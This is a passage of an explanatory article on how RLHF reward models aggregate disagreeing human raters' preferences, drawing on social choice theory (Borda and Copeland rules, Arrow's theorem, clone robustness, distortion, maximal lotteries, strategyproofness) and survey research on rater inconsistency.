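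Comparisons alone can't show which response does more good on average, because they don't record how much the choice matters to each rater. Suppose a majority prefers A. A does more good on average if the majority finds it enormously comforting and the minority barely cares which response it gets, but B does more good if the majority barely cares and the minority finds A unbearable. The win rates would be the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank responses by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

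The Borda rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, A's supporters could falsely say that they prefer C to B. B would then win only 40% of its comparisons with C, its Borda score would fall to 0.4, and A would come first with 0.6. Raters would need to know a lot about the other responses and the other raters to do this on purpose, so it is unlikely in ordinary paid rating work. An organised group with a stake in the outcome might manage it.

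### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. In the example above, the hidden context is whether a rater likes being comforted. It can also be the criterion the rater was applying, the day of the week, or a momentary lapse of judgement. Fitting the reward model averages over all these influences according to the Borda rule.

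Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. If 80% of users come from richer families and would rather read something else, replies that leave out the grant win 80% of comparisons and score 1.39 higher. Suppose the information wastes a few seconds of a richer student's time but tells a poorer student how to afford a degree. Including it would do far more good on average, but the comparisons don't show this.

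The researchers prove that the fitted scores still rank responses by their average benefit if hidden context adds the same pattern of variation to every response. Random slips may come close to meeting this condition, but the Pell Grant reply doesn't, because its value differs between the two groups much more than an ordinary reply's does.

The researchers also tested what happens when the hidden factor is the rating criterion. In half of HH-RLHF, raters had chosen the more helpful response, and in the other half the labels marked the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both together. They then checked how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

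| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model had no information about which criterion applied to a given prompt, so a very helpful answer to a dangerous request could still earn a high score. These reward models date from 2023, and developers have since changed both their data and their safety training. But the mixed labels caused the problem, so a larger network trained on the same mixture would have the same ambiguity.

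To detect such mixtures, Siththaranjan and colleagues had the reward model output a range of plausible scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version, the text of the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. The drop suggested that something outside the text influenced the choices, though the model had no information about the two criteria. When the researchers ranked answers by the low end of the range instead of the middle, the rate at which the model preferred harmful answers fell to between 13% and 20%, with little or no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

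Such a range can show that something is missing, but not what. With three replies, every pair splits 50–50 whether the raters form two equal camps with exactly opposite rankings or are spread evenly over all six possible rankings.

### Taking a vote on each pair first

Keeping only the majority's answer for each pair changes the voting rule, even though it looks like data cleaning. In the example, A beats B and C, and B beats C, so the stored win rates are all 100% or 0%. The proof above applies to these rates too, so the scores now follow the share of majority contests that each response wins. A wins both, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first.

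Copeland's rule ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. A Condorcet winner, if one exists, wins every contest and so comes first. A developer with the 60–40 population would therefore train an assistant towards B by storing every rater's choice, and towards A by storing only majority decisions. Whoever chooses what to store may well regard the decision as a detail of data processing.

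Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, recommend the majority vote for this reason. They suggest that developers with several raters per pair adopt it deliberately, an approach they call Copeland RLHF.

Majority voting also discards the preferences of the 40% of raters who put A last. Every stored result then looks unanimous, so the reward model treats a 60% preference as a near-certainty, and the language model trains against that exaggerated margin. The vote ensures that the majority's first choice wins, but it also makes the trained model less likely to produce anything else.

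### One rater per pair

In practice, most pairs have only one rater, which Xiao and colleagues offer as an explanation of why RLHF works well despite following a rule that can overrule majorities. They assume that every possible pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one rater. Different raters may handle different pairs, and one rater's choices may be cyclic. Every recorded win rate is then 100% or 0%, as it would be after a majority vote, and unmodified standard training follows Copeland's rule. They prove that if the records contain a Condorcet winner, it gets the top score, and if the records contain a complete majority ranking, the scores reproduce it.

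The assumption fits InstructGPT, whose raters ranked several responses at a time, better than it fits datasets in which each response appears in a single comparison. Xiao and colleagues call the result "largely incidental" because it depends on developers not paying a second rater to judge the same pair.

The theorem is also weaker than it may sound, because the "majority" for each pair is a single rater's choice. Suppose the developer picks a separate rater at random from the 60–40 population for each of the three pairs. A wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. B wins both of its own 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three get the same score. B is therefore slightly more likely than A to get the highest score, although 60% of the population prefers A.

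A reward model also learns from thousands of prompts at once. If similar replies recur across many prompts, each judged by a different person, A-like replies will beat B-like ones in about 60% of all comparisons between them. A network that scores replies by their shared features will probably average over those comparisons, which moves its ranking back towards the Borda ranking. The theorem treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't rule this out.

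### How consistent raters produce a cycle

A Condorcet winner doesn't always exist, even if every rater has a clear and consistent ranking. Suppose a third of raters rank the replies A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so each reply loses to one of the others.

No rater has contradicted themselves, because each majority consists of different people. The ABC and CAB groups prefer A to B, the ABC and BCA groups prefer B to C, and the BCA and CAB groups prefer C to A. A single person with all three preferences would seem confused, but no rater here holds all three.

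Bradley-Terry gives every reply in an even cycle like this one the same score, and Copeland's rule also ties them, since each reply wins one contest. A developer who saw only the scores might conclude that raters were indifferent between the replies, even though they all had definite preferences.

If the groups differ in size, voting rules can produce different winners from the same rankings. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

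| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Majorities of raters prefer reply A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8). Three respectable voting rules each pick a different winner. The Borda rule picks C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the reply with the fewest first places, picks A. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority, A over B, and picks B.

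Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one complete, consistent collective ranking. He also required that the collective ranking place A above B whenever everyone prefers A, and that the collective order of A and B depend only on how people rank those two. He proved that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship, which always follows the same person's ranking, meets all these requirements. Conitzer and colleagues say that the usual response is to drop the last requirement and let other options influence the order of A and B. The Borda rule does this, which is why C could decide the earlier contest between A and B.

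Some rules can be better than others despite Arrow's theorem, because they differ in how often they go wrong and in who is harmed when they do. The next section compares some of the alternatives.

### Whether reward models register a dispute

A reward model could at least show that a choice is contested by giving the two responses similar scores. Training on every rater's choice should lead to this, since a 55% win rate corresponds to a score difference of only 0.2. *Diverging Preferences* tested reward models built on Llama 3 8B and two larger ones that were among the best in 2024. The score differences were about as large when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every rater's choice.

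One of the models, which learned to predict raters' scores on a five-point scale, scored responses somewhat closer together when raters disagreed. The average gap between two responses was 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 where they disagreed, and 1.34 where some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Where most raters had called a tie, the gap was 0.86. The model therefore scored strongly divided pairs more like clear wins than like ties.

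The study also tested whether a small margin could identify pairs on which raters disagreed, using a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, so a small margin was, if anything, a slight sign of agreement. Models that predicted a spread of scores did better. The best reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, which is useful but far from reliable.

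Even with a perfect fit, a near-zero margin between two responses' scores can mean either that raters find them equally good or that half of the raters love the one that the other half hate. A single score per response can't distinguish these cases. In the first, an assistant can give either response, but in the second it might be better to ask the user what they want.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* later tested several reward models in place of one. The researchers trained each new model to correct the errors left by the earlier ones, and treated each model's preferred response as a weighted vote. With two to four models, the votes matched the raters' actual splits better than a single model that always voted for the majority's choice. The comparison slightly favors the group because it ignores the size of a single model's margin. A Bradley-Terry model that correctly predicted a 60–40 split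 would match the raters perfectly, yet the test would count it as a vote for one side. The result therefore shows that a small group of models can represent disagreement, but it doesn't show that a single well-fitted model can't.

AI judges also tend to pick a winner when raters disagree. *Diverging Preferences* tested a language model judge that could declare a tie. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner for 73.8% of the pairs on which raters disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner for 57.3% of the contested pairs and 64.6% of the agreed ones. When raters were divided over whether the assistant should have refused a request, the judge preferred the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. If a developer uses such a judge to label training data, the reward model receives one side of the dispute as the correct answer.

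## When does the combined score mislead, and do other rules do better?

A reward model that ranks responses by average win rate can mislead even if raters answer carefully and the model fits the data perfectly. Researchers have proposed other ways of combining raters' choices, but each needs extra information or lacks something the ordinary method provides.

### Near-duplicate replies

Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies, from best to worst, as A, B, C; 25% rank them B, A, C; and 15% rank them B, C, A. The developer then samples a fourth reply, a paraphrase of C that raters treat exactly like C.

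| Reply | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Average before the paraphrase | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 85% | 0.725 | 0.767 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 0.80 |

A led before the paraphrase was added. B overtakes it because the paraphrase is another reply that B always beats, while A beats it only 85% of the time. In the fitted scores, A's lead of 0.09 becomes a lead of 0.16 for B. If the starting model was equally likely to give either reply, the ideal trained model at β = 5 goes from giving A about 1.5 times as often as B to giving B more than twice as often as A. This happens even though the raters' preferences haven't changed and the paraphrase adds no information about A or B.

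Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model tends to produce a few kinds of answer to a prompt, in many slightly different wordings. A developer can find and merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to keep out of the data.

In voting theory, a rule is independent of clones if adding a duplicate candidate never changes the winner. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt this idea to reward models. They require that a new response very close to an existing one receive nearly the same score and leave the other scores nearly unchanged. They prove that standard Bradley-Terry fitting fails this test, and propose a weighted loss that passes it.

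The weighted loss treats each response as a point in a space, usually its embedding. A response's weight is the share of the whole space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Responses in a crowded area therefore have small weights, and isolated ones have large weights. Training then minimises

−Σ w(y) · w(z) · P(y preferred to z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))

plus a small penalty for large scores. The sum covers every pair of responses, and w is the weight.

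Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with a square that has responses at three of its corners. The two at opposite corners have weights of 0.375 each, and the one between them has 0.25. They then add a near-copy of one of the opposite pair, a short way along the edge. The original's weight falls from 0.375 to 0.025, the near-copy gets 0.395, and neither of the other two loses more than 0.035. The uneven split between the original and its near-copy hardly matters, because raters judge the two almost identically. In the example with A, B and C, if C and its paraphrase share C's original weight, A leads again by 0.725 to 0.70.

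The researchers tried the method on one prompt, "Describe Paris". They used GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With ordinary training, romance had the highest average score on the original dataset, but art had the highest once the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weighted loss, the averages for all three topics stayed roughly the same. The test shows that the problem can occur in a neural network, but the raters were simulated and the researchers built the imbalance into the data. Procaccia and colleagues say that the test doesn't show how common near-duplicates are in practice.

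The weighted loss works only as well as its measure of similarity. The proof depends on raters' preferences changing gradually with distance, so that nearby responses get similar judgements. The blunt and warm replies to the panicking speaker both recommend practice and sleep, so an embedding that mostly captured subject matter might place them close together. The method would then treat them as copies of each other, even though they divide raters. A garbled reply could also get a large weight just because it is unlike any other. Halpern and colleagues describe the method as shifting the developer's burden from finding duplicates to deciding when two responses count as close.

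### Overruling every rater

If every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred one should have the higher score. All the standard voting rules meet this requirement, and so does the Bradley-Terry fit when each response's score can be set independently. But a real reward model computes every score from the same features, and Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that such a model can give the higher score to the response that every rater likes less.

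Their construction uses six responses with two features each. Suppose the features are length and warmth, measured from an arbitrary zero. Three-quarters of raters like both but give warmth four times as much weight as length. The other quarter want short responses and don't care about warmth. Three of the responses are the main ones, and each has a slightly shorter twin. The twin of the short, cold response is also slightly warmer.

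| Reply | Length | Warmth | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and warm | 2 | 1 | 1.51 |
| Its twin | 1.9 | 1 | 1.44 |
| Medium and warm | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Its twin | 0.9 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Short and cold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its twin | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.07 |

The reward model gives the last reply a lower score than the one above it, even though every rater prefers the last reply. The majority values the extra warmth more than the lost length, and the minority prefers the last reply because it is shorter.

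It does so because it gives length a weight of 0.71 and warmth a weight of only 0.08. Three-quarters of raters prefer the long reply to the medium one, and the same share prefer the medium reply to the short, cold one, so the best fit puts similar gaps between the three scores. The long and medium replies differ only in length, so length must explain that whole gap. The same difference in length then explains most of the gap between the medium and short replies, leaving almost none for warmth to explain. The unanimous pair shifts the weights in the other direction, but only weakly, because its two replies differ so little.

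Ge and colleagues prove that fitting scores with any of a wide class of loss functions, including the Bradley-Terry loss, can overrule a unanimous preference. They also show that storing only the majority's choice for each pair doesn't solve the problem, because every rule that fits linear scores from those choices alone can do the same.

Ge and colleagues propose a modified form of Copeland's rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that some choice of feature weights could place there, and picks the one that beats the most other responses by majority vote. It never places a response below one that every rater considers worse. To use the rule, a developer needs to know which response the majority prefers in every pair and which pairs are unanimous. A dataset with one rater per pair contains neither, although they suggest estimating both by sampling,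 or by first fitting a separate model to each rater. The rule also only ranks the responses, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between their scores.

A clear-cut case of this failure is probably rare. Raters agree on too few pairs for unanimity to be common, and Halpern and colleagues say they study unanimity because it is the strongest signal raters can send, not because they expect it often. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and give no estimate of how often the failure happens. Their proof also assumes fixed features, whereas many developers train the features along with the final layer. But Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that the failure extends to richer models, so a more flexible network doesn't remove it entirely.

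In the example, the harm is small too. The two replies are nearly identical, and at β = 5 the trained model would favour the worse one by only 1.4 to 1. The underlying cause may matter more than unanimity. Features of real responses are correlated, so a reward model can attribute to length a preference that raters have for something else. That error would affect every reply in which the two features don't follow the usual correlation, whether or not raters are unanimous.

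### How much a choice matters to each rater

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B by 0.1 on the scale of reward model scores, and 40% prefer B to A by 3. Averaged over all raters, B is better by 1.14, because the minority's preference is so much stronger than the majority's.

If raters always pick their favourite, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score. If each rater instead chooses with the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives for their own gap, A wins only

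0.6 × σ(0.1) + 0.4 × σ(−3) ≈ 33%

and B gets the higher score. Raters with a mild preference pick the other reply nearly half the time, while those with a strong preference almost never do. Inconsistency, which looks like a defect in the data, therefore carries information about how much people care.

Comparisons give incomplete information about how strongly raters prefer a reply, because the sigmoid curve flattens out. A rater whose scores for two replies differ by 5 already picks the higher-scored one more than 99% of the time, so a gap of 10 looks almost the same. Suppose everyone prefers A to B by 0.4. A wins 60% of comparisons and is the better reply. If instead 70% of raters prefer A by 1.8 and 30% prefer B by 10, A still wins 60%, but B is better on average by 1.74. No method can tell these two populations apart using the win rate alone. Procaccia and colleagues prove that any method's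 scores can be arbitrarily far from the raters' average, even with unlimited comparisons of two replies and only two raters, if their tastes differ.

No rule always finds the best response, so researchers measure how bad a rule's choice can be. Their measure, called distortion, is the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare the rule achieves, in the worst case among all populations that could have produced the observed win rates. A rule with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best average welfare, while a rule with a distortion of 10 can achieve as little as a tenth of it.

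Halpern and colleagues report bounds that Gölz et al. proved in 2025. The bounds hold if each response is worth between 0 and 1 to each rater, and a rater prefers y to z with probability σ(η × (worth of y − worth of z)). Here η measures how precisely raters choose, and is unrelated to the tilt strength β. At η = 10, a rater picks the better response 73% of the time when the difference in worth is 0.1, and over 99% of the time when it is 0.5.

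If training has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the assistant always gives the response the reward model scores highest, the worst-case distortion is at least about η and at most a constant times η². When each rater contributes a single comparison, every rule has a distortion of at least about η/2. These approximations improve as η grows. At η = 10, they suggest that following the reward model can yield as little as a tenth of the achievable welfare, and that no rule can guarantee more than about a fifth.

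The bounds get worse as raters become more precise because, as in the example, precise raters reveal which response they prefer but not by how much. For imprecise raters, the relevant part of the sigmoid is nearly straight, so win rates come close to tracking average benefit, provided there are enough comparisons. A developer who trained raters to be perfectly consistent would make this particular problem worse. However, the bounds describe the worst mathematically possible population, and an ordinary one may lose much less.

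It helps to collect more than one comparison from each rater. Halpern and colleagues describe two 2026 results, by Chidambaram et al. and by Ge et al., about what a developer can't learn from a single comparison per rater, such as whether a 50% win rate comes from indifference or from strong opposing preferences. With two comparisons per rater, a developer can work out how the types of rater are distributed, if the way preferences depend on features meets some conditions.

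Suppose each rater compares a warm and a blunt reply to two different prompts. If raters are indifferent, about half will choose one of each. If they are polarised, with half preferring each style, nearly every rater will choose the same style for both prompts. Warmth wins about 50% of comparisons in both cases, but mixed choices are common only in the first.

A developer who knows the distribution can pursue goals other than the highest average. Suppose one response is worth 2 to every rater, and another is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but a developer who multiplies the values instead of adding them would choose the first, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Halpern and colleagues also mention that developers could learn more about raters' preferences by asking them to pick the best of three responses and by recording how long they take to decide.

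Asking raters for a second comparison should take little extra work, because they already judge many items each and a developer mostly needs to record who gave which answer. The harder requirement is that a rater's preferences follow from known features in a fairly regular way. If they don't, the second answer may be much less informative.

### Choosing a mixture of replies

In the earlier example with 23 voters, majorities preferred A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8, so no single reply can satisfy every majority. A maximal lottery gives each reply a probability of being chosen, so that no other lottery beats it on average in majority comparisons.

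To find it, let M(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A mix p is a maximal lottery if

Σ p(y) · q(z) · M(y, z) ≥ 0 for every other mix q

For the 23 voters, the solution gives A 3/11 of the time, B 7/11 and C 1/11. Against an opponent that always gives A, the mix loses by one vote when it gives B and wins by seven when it gives C. It gives B seven times as often as C, so its losses and wins cancel on average. They also cancel against an opponent that always gives B or always gives C. Each reply's share is proportional to the majority in the contest between the other two. B gets the largest share because C beats A by seven votes, the largest majority of the three. B's only loss is to A, by one vote, the smallest majority.

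Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos et al. introduced in 2024, applies this idea to a whole language model. The developer fits a preference model, which takes two responses together and predicts how often raters will prefer one to the other. Unlike a reward model, it can represent a cycle. Training is then a game in which two language models answer the same prompt, and each is trained to produce the response raters would prefer. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing only its own answers. In practice a single model plays against versions of itself, and Halpern and colleagues say several recent training methods follow this template.

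For one prompt with a fixed list of responses and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the equilibrium is the maximal lottery. Its worst-case distortion is at most about η/2, the lowest that any rule seeing one comparison per rater can guarantee. By this measure, following a reward model can be at least twice as bad. The guarantee also holds with the usual penalty, at any strength, if the equilibrium is compared with the best model that stays equally close to the starting model.

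But the maximal lottery poorly represents a minority that loses every vote. If one reply beats each of the others, the lottery always gives that reply, however narrow the majorities. For the panicking speaker, it gives the very sympathetic reply every time, although 40% of raters rank that reply last. The lottery randomizes among replies only to resolve a cycle or, sometimes, a tie.

Exact copies don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues report that a near-copy can change it, however close the copy is. The lottery also depends on how noisy raters' choices are. In the example of the mild majority and the strong minority, it would always give A if raters picked their favourites, and always give B if they chose with Bradley-Terry noise, as the distortion guarantee assumes.

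The theorems also assume that the developer knows the win rates and reaches the equilibrium. A preference model has to estimate those rates from sparse comparisons, using a network that generalises from one reply to another, much as a reward model does. The distortion bounds don't show whether the theoretical advantage survives this estimation, so that has to be tested empirically.

### Several scores, and floors for the worst-off

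A developer can also replace the single score with a range of scores for each response or a vote among a small group of reward models, as the previous section described.

Group-specific methods sort raters by demographics or past choices and fit a reward model to each group. This postpones the decision about how to treat disagreement until the assistant is in use. The assistant could then show several answers, ask users which group's style they prefer, pick a group at random each time, or try to write a reply that every group accepts. Personalised methods estimate scores for each user. Since one user supplies few comparisons, these methods describe everyone by a small set of shared characteristics and estimate where the user falls on each. Personalisation might be enough for the presentation prompt, but Halpern and colleagues warn that it can narrow the information people see and reinforce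 what they already believe.

When everyone has to share one model, a max-min objective chooses the model that gives the most benefit to whoever benefits least. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat this as an extreme case of a welfare floor, a minimum benefit the model must provide to every rater. They measure benefit against a coin toss between the two responses. The developer maximises the average benefit while keeping every rater at or above the floor. The solution is an ordinary weighted average that gives extra weight to raters who would otherwise fall below the floor.

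In the example of the mild majority and strong minority, a floor can block a large gain for one group to prevent a trivial loss to the other. Always giving B improves on the coin toss by 0.57 on average, but it leaves each member of the majority 0.05 worse off, which a floor of zero forbids. If this pair is the only one to decide, the coin toss is the only choice that harms nobody. Across many prompts, the developer has more options because a group that loses a little on one can gain on another.

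Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the effect for 2,387 raters in Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences among language model responses. They described each response by 15 features and fitted linear preferences to each rater. Maximising the average left some raters worse off than a coin toss would, and so did ordinary RLHF. Floors removed this harm. The average benefit fell as the researchers raised the floor, and most of the drop came from protecting a small number of raters. These results are calculated from fitted preferences, and nobody trained or used an assistant with a floor. If the 15 features miss something that a rater cares about, the floor doesn't protect it.

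### Raters who answer strategically

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. The Borda rule isn't strategyproof, because A's supporters in the earlier example could get a result they liked better by pretending to prefer C to B.

One strategyproof method is called random dictatorship. For each prompt, it picks a rater at random and answers as that rater would. Raters have no reason to lie, because their answers count only when they alone decide. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, if benefit is linear in known features, a developer can build a single model with the same average effect on each rater as random dictatorship, or get as close to one as they like. A broader class of strategyproof rules holds a vote on each pair of responses. These rules count only which response each rater picks, and an extra vote for a response never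 makes it less likely to be chosen.

The drawback of random dictatorship is that it ignores how strongly raters care. If 1% of raters care enormously and 99% barely care, the 99% still determine 99% of the answers. Its worst-case distortion therefore has no upper limit. In the four datasets examined, which covered kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the loss was limited because minorities with strong preferences rarely faced indifferent majorities.

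The same paper proves that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof if raters always choose the response they prefer and the finished model chooses between the same kinds of pairs with the probabilities it learned. The result differs from the Borda example because the two models use their scores differently. In the proof, the model picks C over B about as often as raters did, so raters who lie about that pair get C in cases where they wanted B. In the Borda example, strong training pushes the assistant towards the single top-scoring reply, so C hardly ever appears and the lie doesn't hurt A's supporters.

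Kleine Buening et al. (2026) addressed manipulation during training, when labels are noisy and limited in number. Their method, Median-of-MLEs, is approximately strategyproof. A median suits this problem because, unlike an average, it doesn't move further when one person exaggerates.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider strategic answering less pressing in RLHF than in elections. An election has a few candidates and one winner, whereas a reward model can score any number of responses, and each rater sees only a tiny sample of them. They cite a 2023 study of ordinary classifiers in which about 10% of the people supplying labels had to coordinate to change the result substantially. Paid raters have little reason to organise on that scale. The risk seems greater when a product collects comparisons from the public, who have a stake in what the assistant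 says and can take part in large numbers.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

As the previous section explained, only dictatorship meets all of the requirements for a collective ranking in Arrow's theorem. Mishra (2023) applies the theorem to RLHF in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* and concludes that no unique voting rule can align a model while treating all raters equally. He also uses a related theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to conclude that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible".

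The Borda rule and Copeland's rule both treat all raters equally, and they violate only one of the theorem's requirements, that other options not affect the order of a pair. Fair rules can disagree, so a developer has to choose among them, but the theorem doesn't show that no rule is acceptable.

The theorem also covers only rules that take in rankings and produce a ranking. Arrow's framework leaves out how strongly raters feel, which a developer may be able to learn, and a maximal lottery produces probabilities instead of a ranking. Dai and Fleisig think voting theory's requirements need restating for RLHF, because a reward model also has to score responses that nobody has judged. They warn against reading Arrow's theorem as proof that public input can't work.

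Sen's theorem shows that a rule can't always let two people each decide a private matter, such as the colour of their own walls, and also respect every unanimous preference. Mishra illustrates it with two raters and three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that it is more complicated than that. One rater ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the other ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". He lets the first rater decide between "complicated" and "fascist", and the second between "not fascist" and "complicated". But "not fascist" then wins without contradiction, because there is no statement that both raters prefer to it. Sen's own example produces a contradiction because both people agree on a ranking that conflicts with their private decisions. What an assistant tells all its users about a party also isn't a private matter.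 When a preference is private, such as the tone of advice about a presentation, the assistant can give different users different replies.

Arrow's theorem implies that any ranking rule that meets its other requirements must sometimes let a third reply affect the order of two others. For reward models, this means a better loss function cannot completely remove the influence of sampled replies on the scores, though a developer can still rule out particular kinds of influence. The weighted loss of Procaccia and colleagues does this for near-duplicates, whose influence is the hardest to justify because a paraphrase adds almost no information about what raters want.

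Mishra also proposes that developers state their voting rule in the documentation published with each model. This is sensible even without an impossibility theorem, because the winning reply can depend on whether the developer stores every rater's choice or only the majority's. Developers could also use different rules for different prompts. Dai and Fleisig cite the political theorist David Miller's argument that the Borda rule often works well, but that some fundamental questions of value may call for a straightforward majority. They contrast choosing the best way to explain a maths problem with choosing how to discuss a conspiracy theory. A compromise that nobody minds may be right for the maths problem, but an assistant that sought a compromise on the conspiracy theory could end up saying very little.

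## Do raters give the same answer twice?

Suppose a rater chooses the warm reply for the panicking speaker on Monday and the blunt one on Thursday. This may be random variation, if the two replies seemed nearly equal and the choice could have gone either way both times. It may be sensitivity to wording or order, if, for example, the instructions changed or the replies switched sides. Or it may be drift, if the rater has come to want something different. The Bradley-Terry model allows for random variation, but not for the other two.

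### How much inconsistency the model expects

If a rater picks reply A with probability p each time, and the second choice doesn't depend on the first, the probability of the same answer twice is

p² + (1 − p)²

When p is 75%, this is 62.5%, so a rater who behaves exactly as the model assumes will contradict themselves on more than a third of such pairs. Test-retest agreement is how often a rater gives the same answer to the same item on two occasions. It is evidence against the model only if it differs from the value this formula gives.

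Random variation alone can't push agreement below 50%, and it produces as many switches from A to B as from B to A. Neither has to be true when the wording changes. Suppose new instructions to be brief cut a rater's probability of choosing the warm reply from 75% to 40%. The rater then gives the same answer under both sets of instructions only 45% of the time (0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60), and most of the switches are from the warm reply to the blunt one. Drift makes agreement fall as the time between the two occasions grows.

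Asking raters the same question twice can also show whether a 75% win rate comes from raters who all waver or from two groups with firm preferences, which can't be determined from the fitted scores. Raters would repeat their answer 62.5% of the time if each one independently chose the winner with 75% probability on each asking, and every time if their preferences were firm.

### Answers without opinions

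Survey researchers studied this problem long before reward models existed. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Philip Converse (1964) analyzed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected from random answers. On one question, about the government's role in housing and electric power, answers from 1956 predicted those of 1960 as well as answers from 1958 did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have predicted better. Converse concluded that a small group held firm opinions and the rest answered more or less at random. An answer from someone with no opinion on the question is called a non-attitude. The political scientist Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague survey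 questions could produce the same instability in people who did have opinions.

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) reported a systematic inconsistency in people's preferences. They offered people one bet with a high chance of a modest prize and another with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, and the opposite reversal was much rarer. Raters may likewise order two replies differently when they choose between them than when they score each one, although some developers convert scores into comparisons as if both methods gave the same order.

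In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) showed that wording affects people's choices. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain and the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group read the same programmes described by the number who would die, and only 22% chose the certain option.

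In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often have no existing ranking to consult. A constructed preference is one they form when asked, from whatever considerations are salient at the time. The same rater will choose the warm reply when thinking of the speaker's panic and the blunt one when thinking of the approaching deadline. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference has a reason behind it, so it contains some information about what the rater values.

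In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that both problems affect RLHF. They say developers should check whether raters' answers are preferences at all before working out how to combine them. Besides non-attitudes and constructed preferences, they identify genuine preferences and measurement artefacts, which come from confusing tasks or careless reading. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that training on a constructed preference can be defensible. A rater who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a measurable weak preference, but Ghafouri and colleagues worry that a noise model can't distinguish this rater from one who has no preference or one who is reacting to the wording.

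### The same text with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues tested their argument on two existing datasets. One was PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and recorded 8,011 of their conversations with 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, saw up to four responses from different models, and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. In later turns, participants rated two responses at a time, both from the model they had scored highest. Kirk and colleagues concede that using a slider takes more thought than a simple choice and adds noise to each person's answers.

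Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts within each rater's conversations. They embedded the prompts and treated two as similar if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical text, was at least 0.90. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more. By this test, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. Yet they also report that the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs, and conclude that inconsistency is routine for the typical rater.

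The 19.9% overall rate and the 56.4% median probably describe different sets of pairs. The paper's appendix describes a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, also with a similarity of at least 0.90, in which 54.9% were inconsistent, which is close to the median. The median could also exceed the overall rate if a few consistent raters supplied most of the pairs, but different sets are a simpler explanation.

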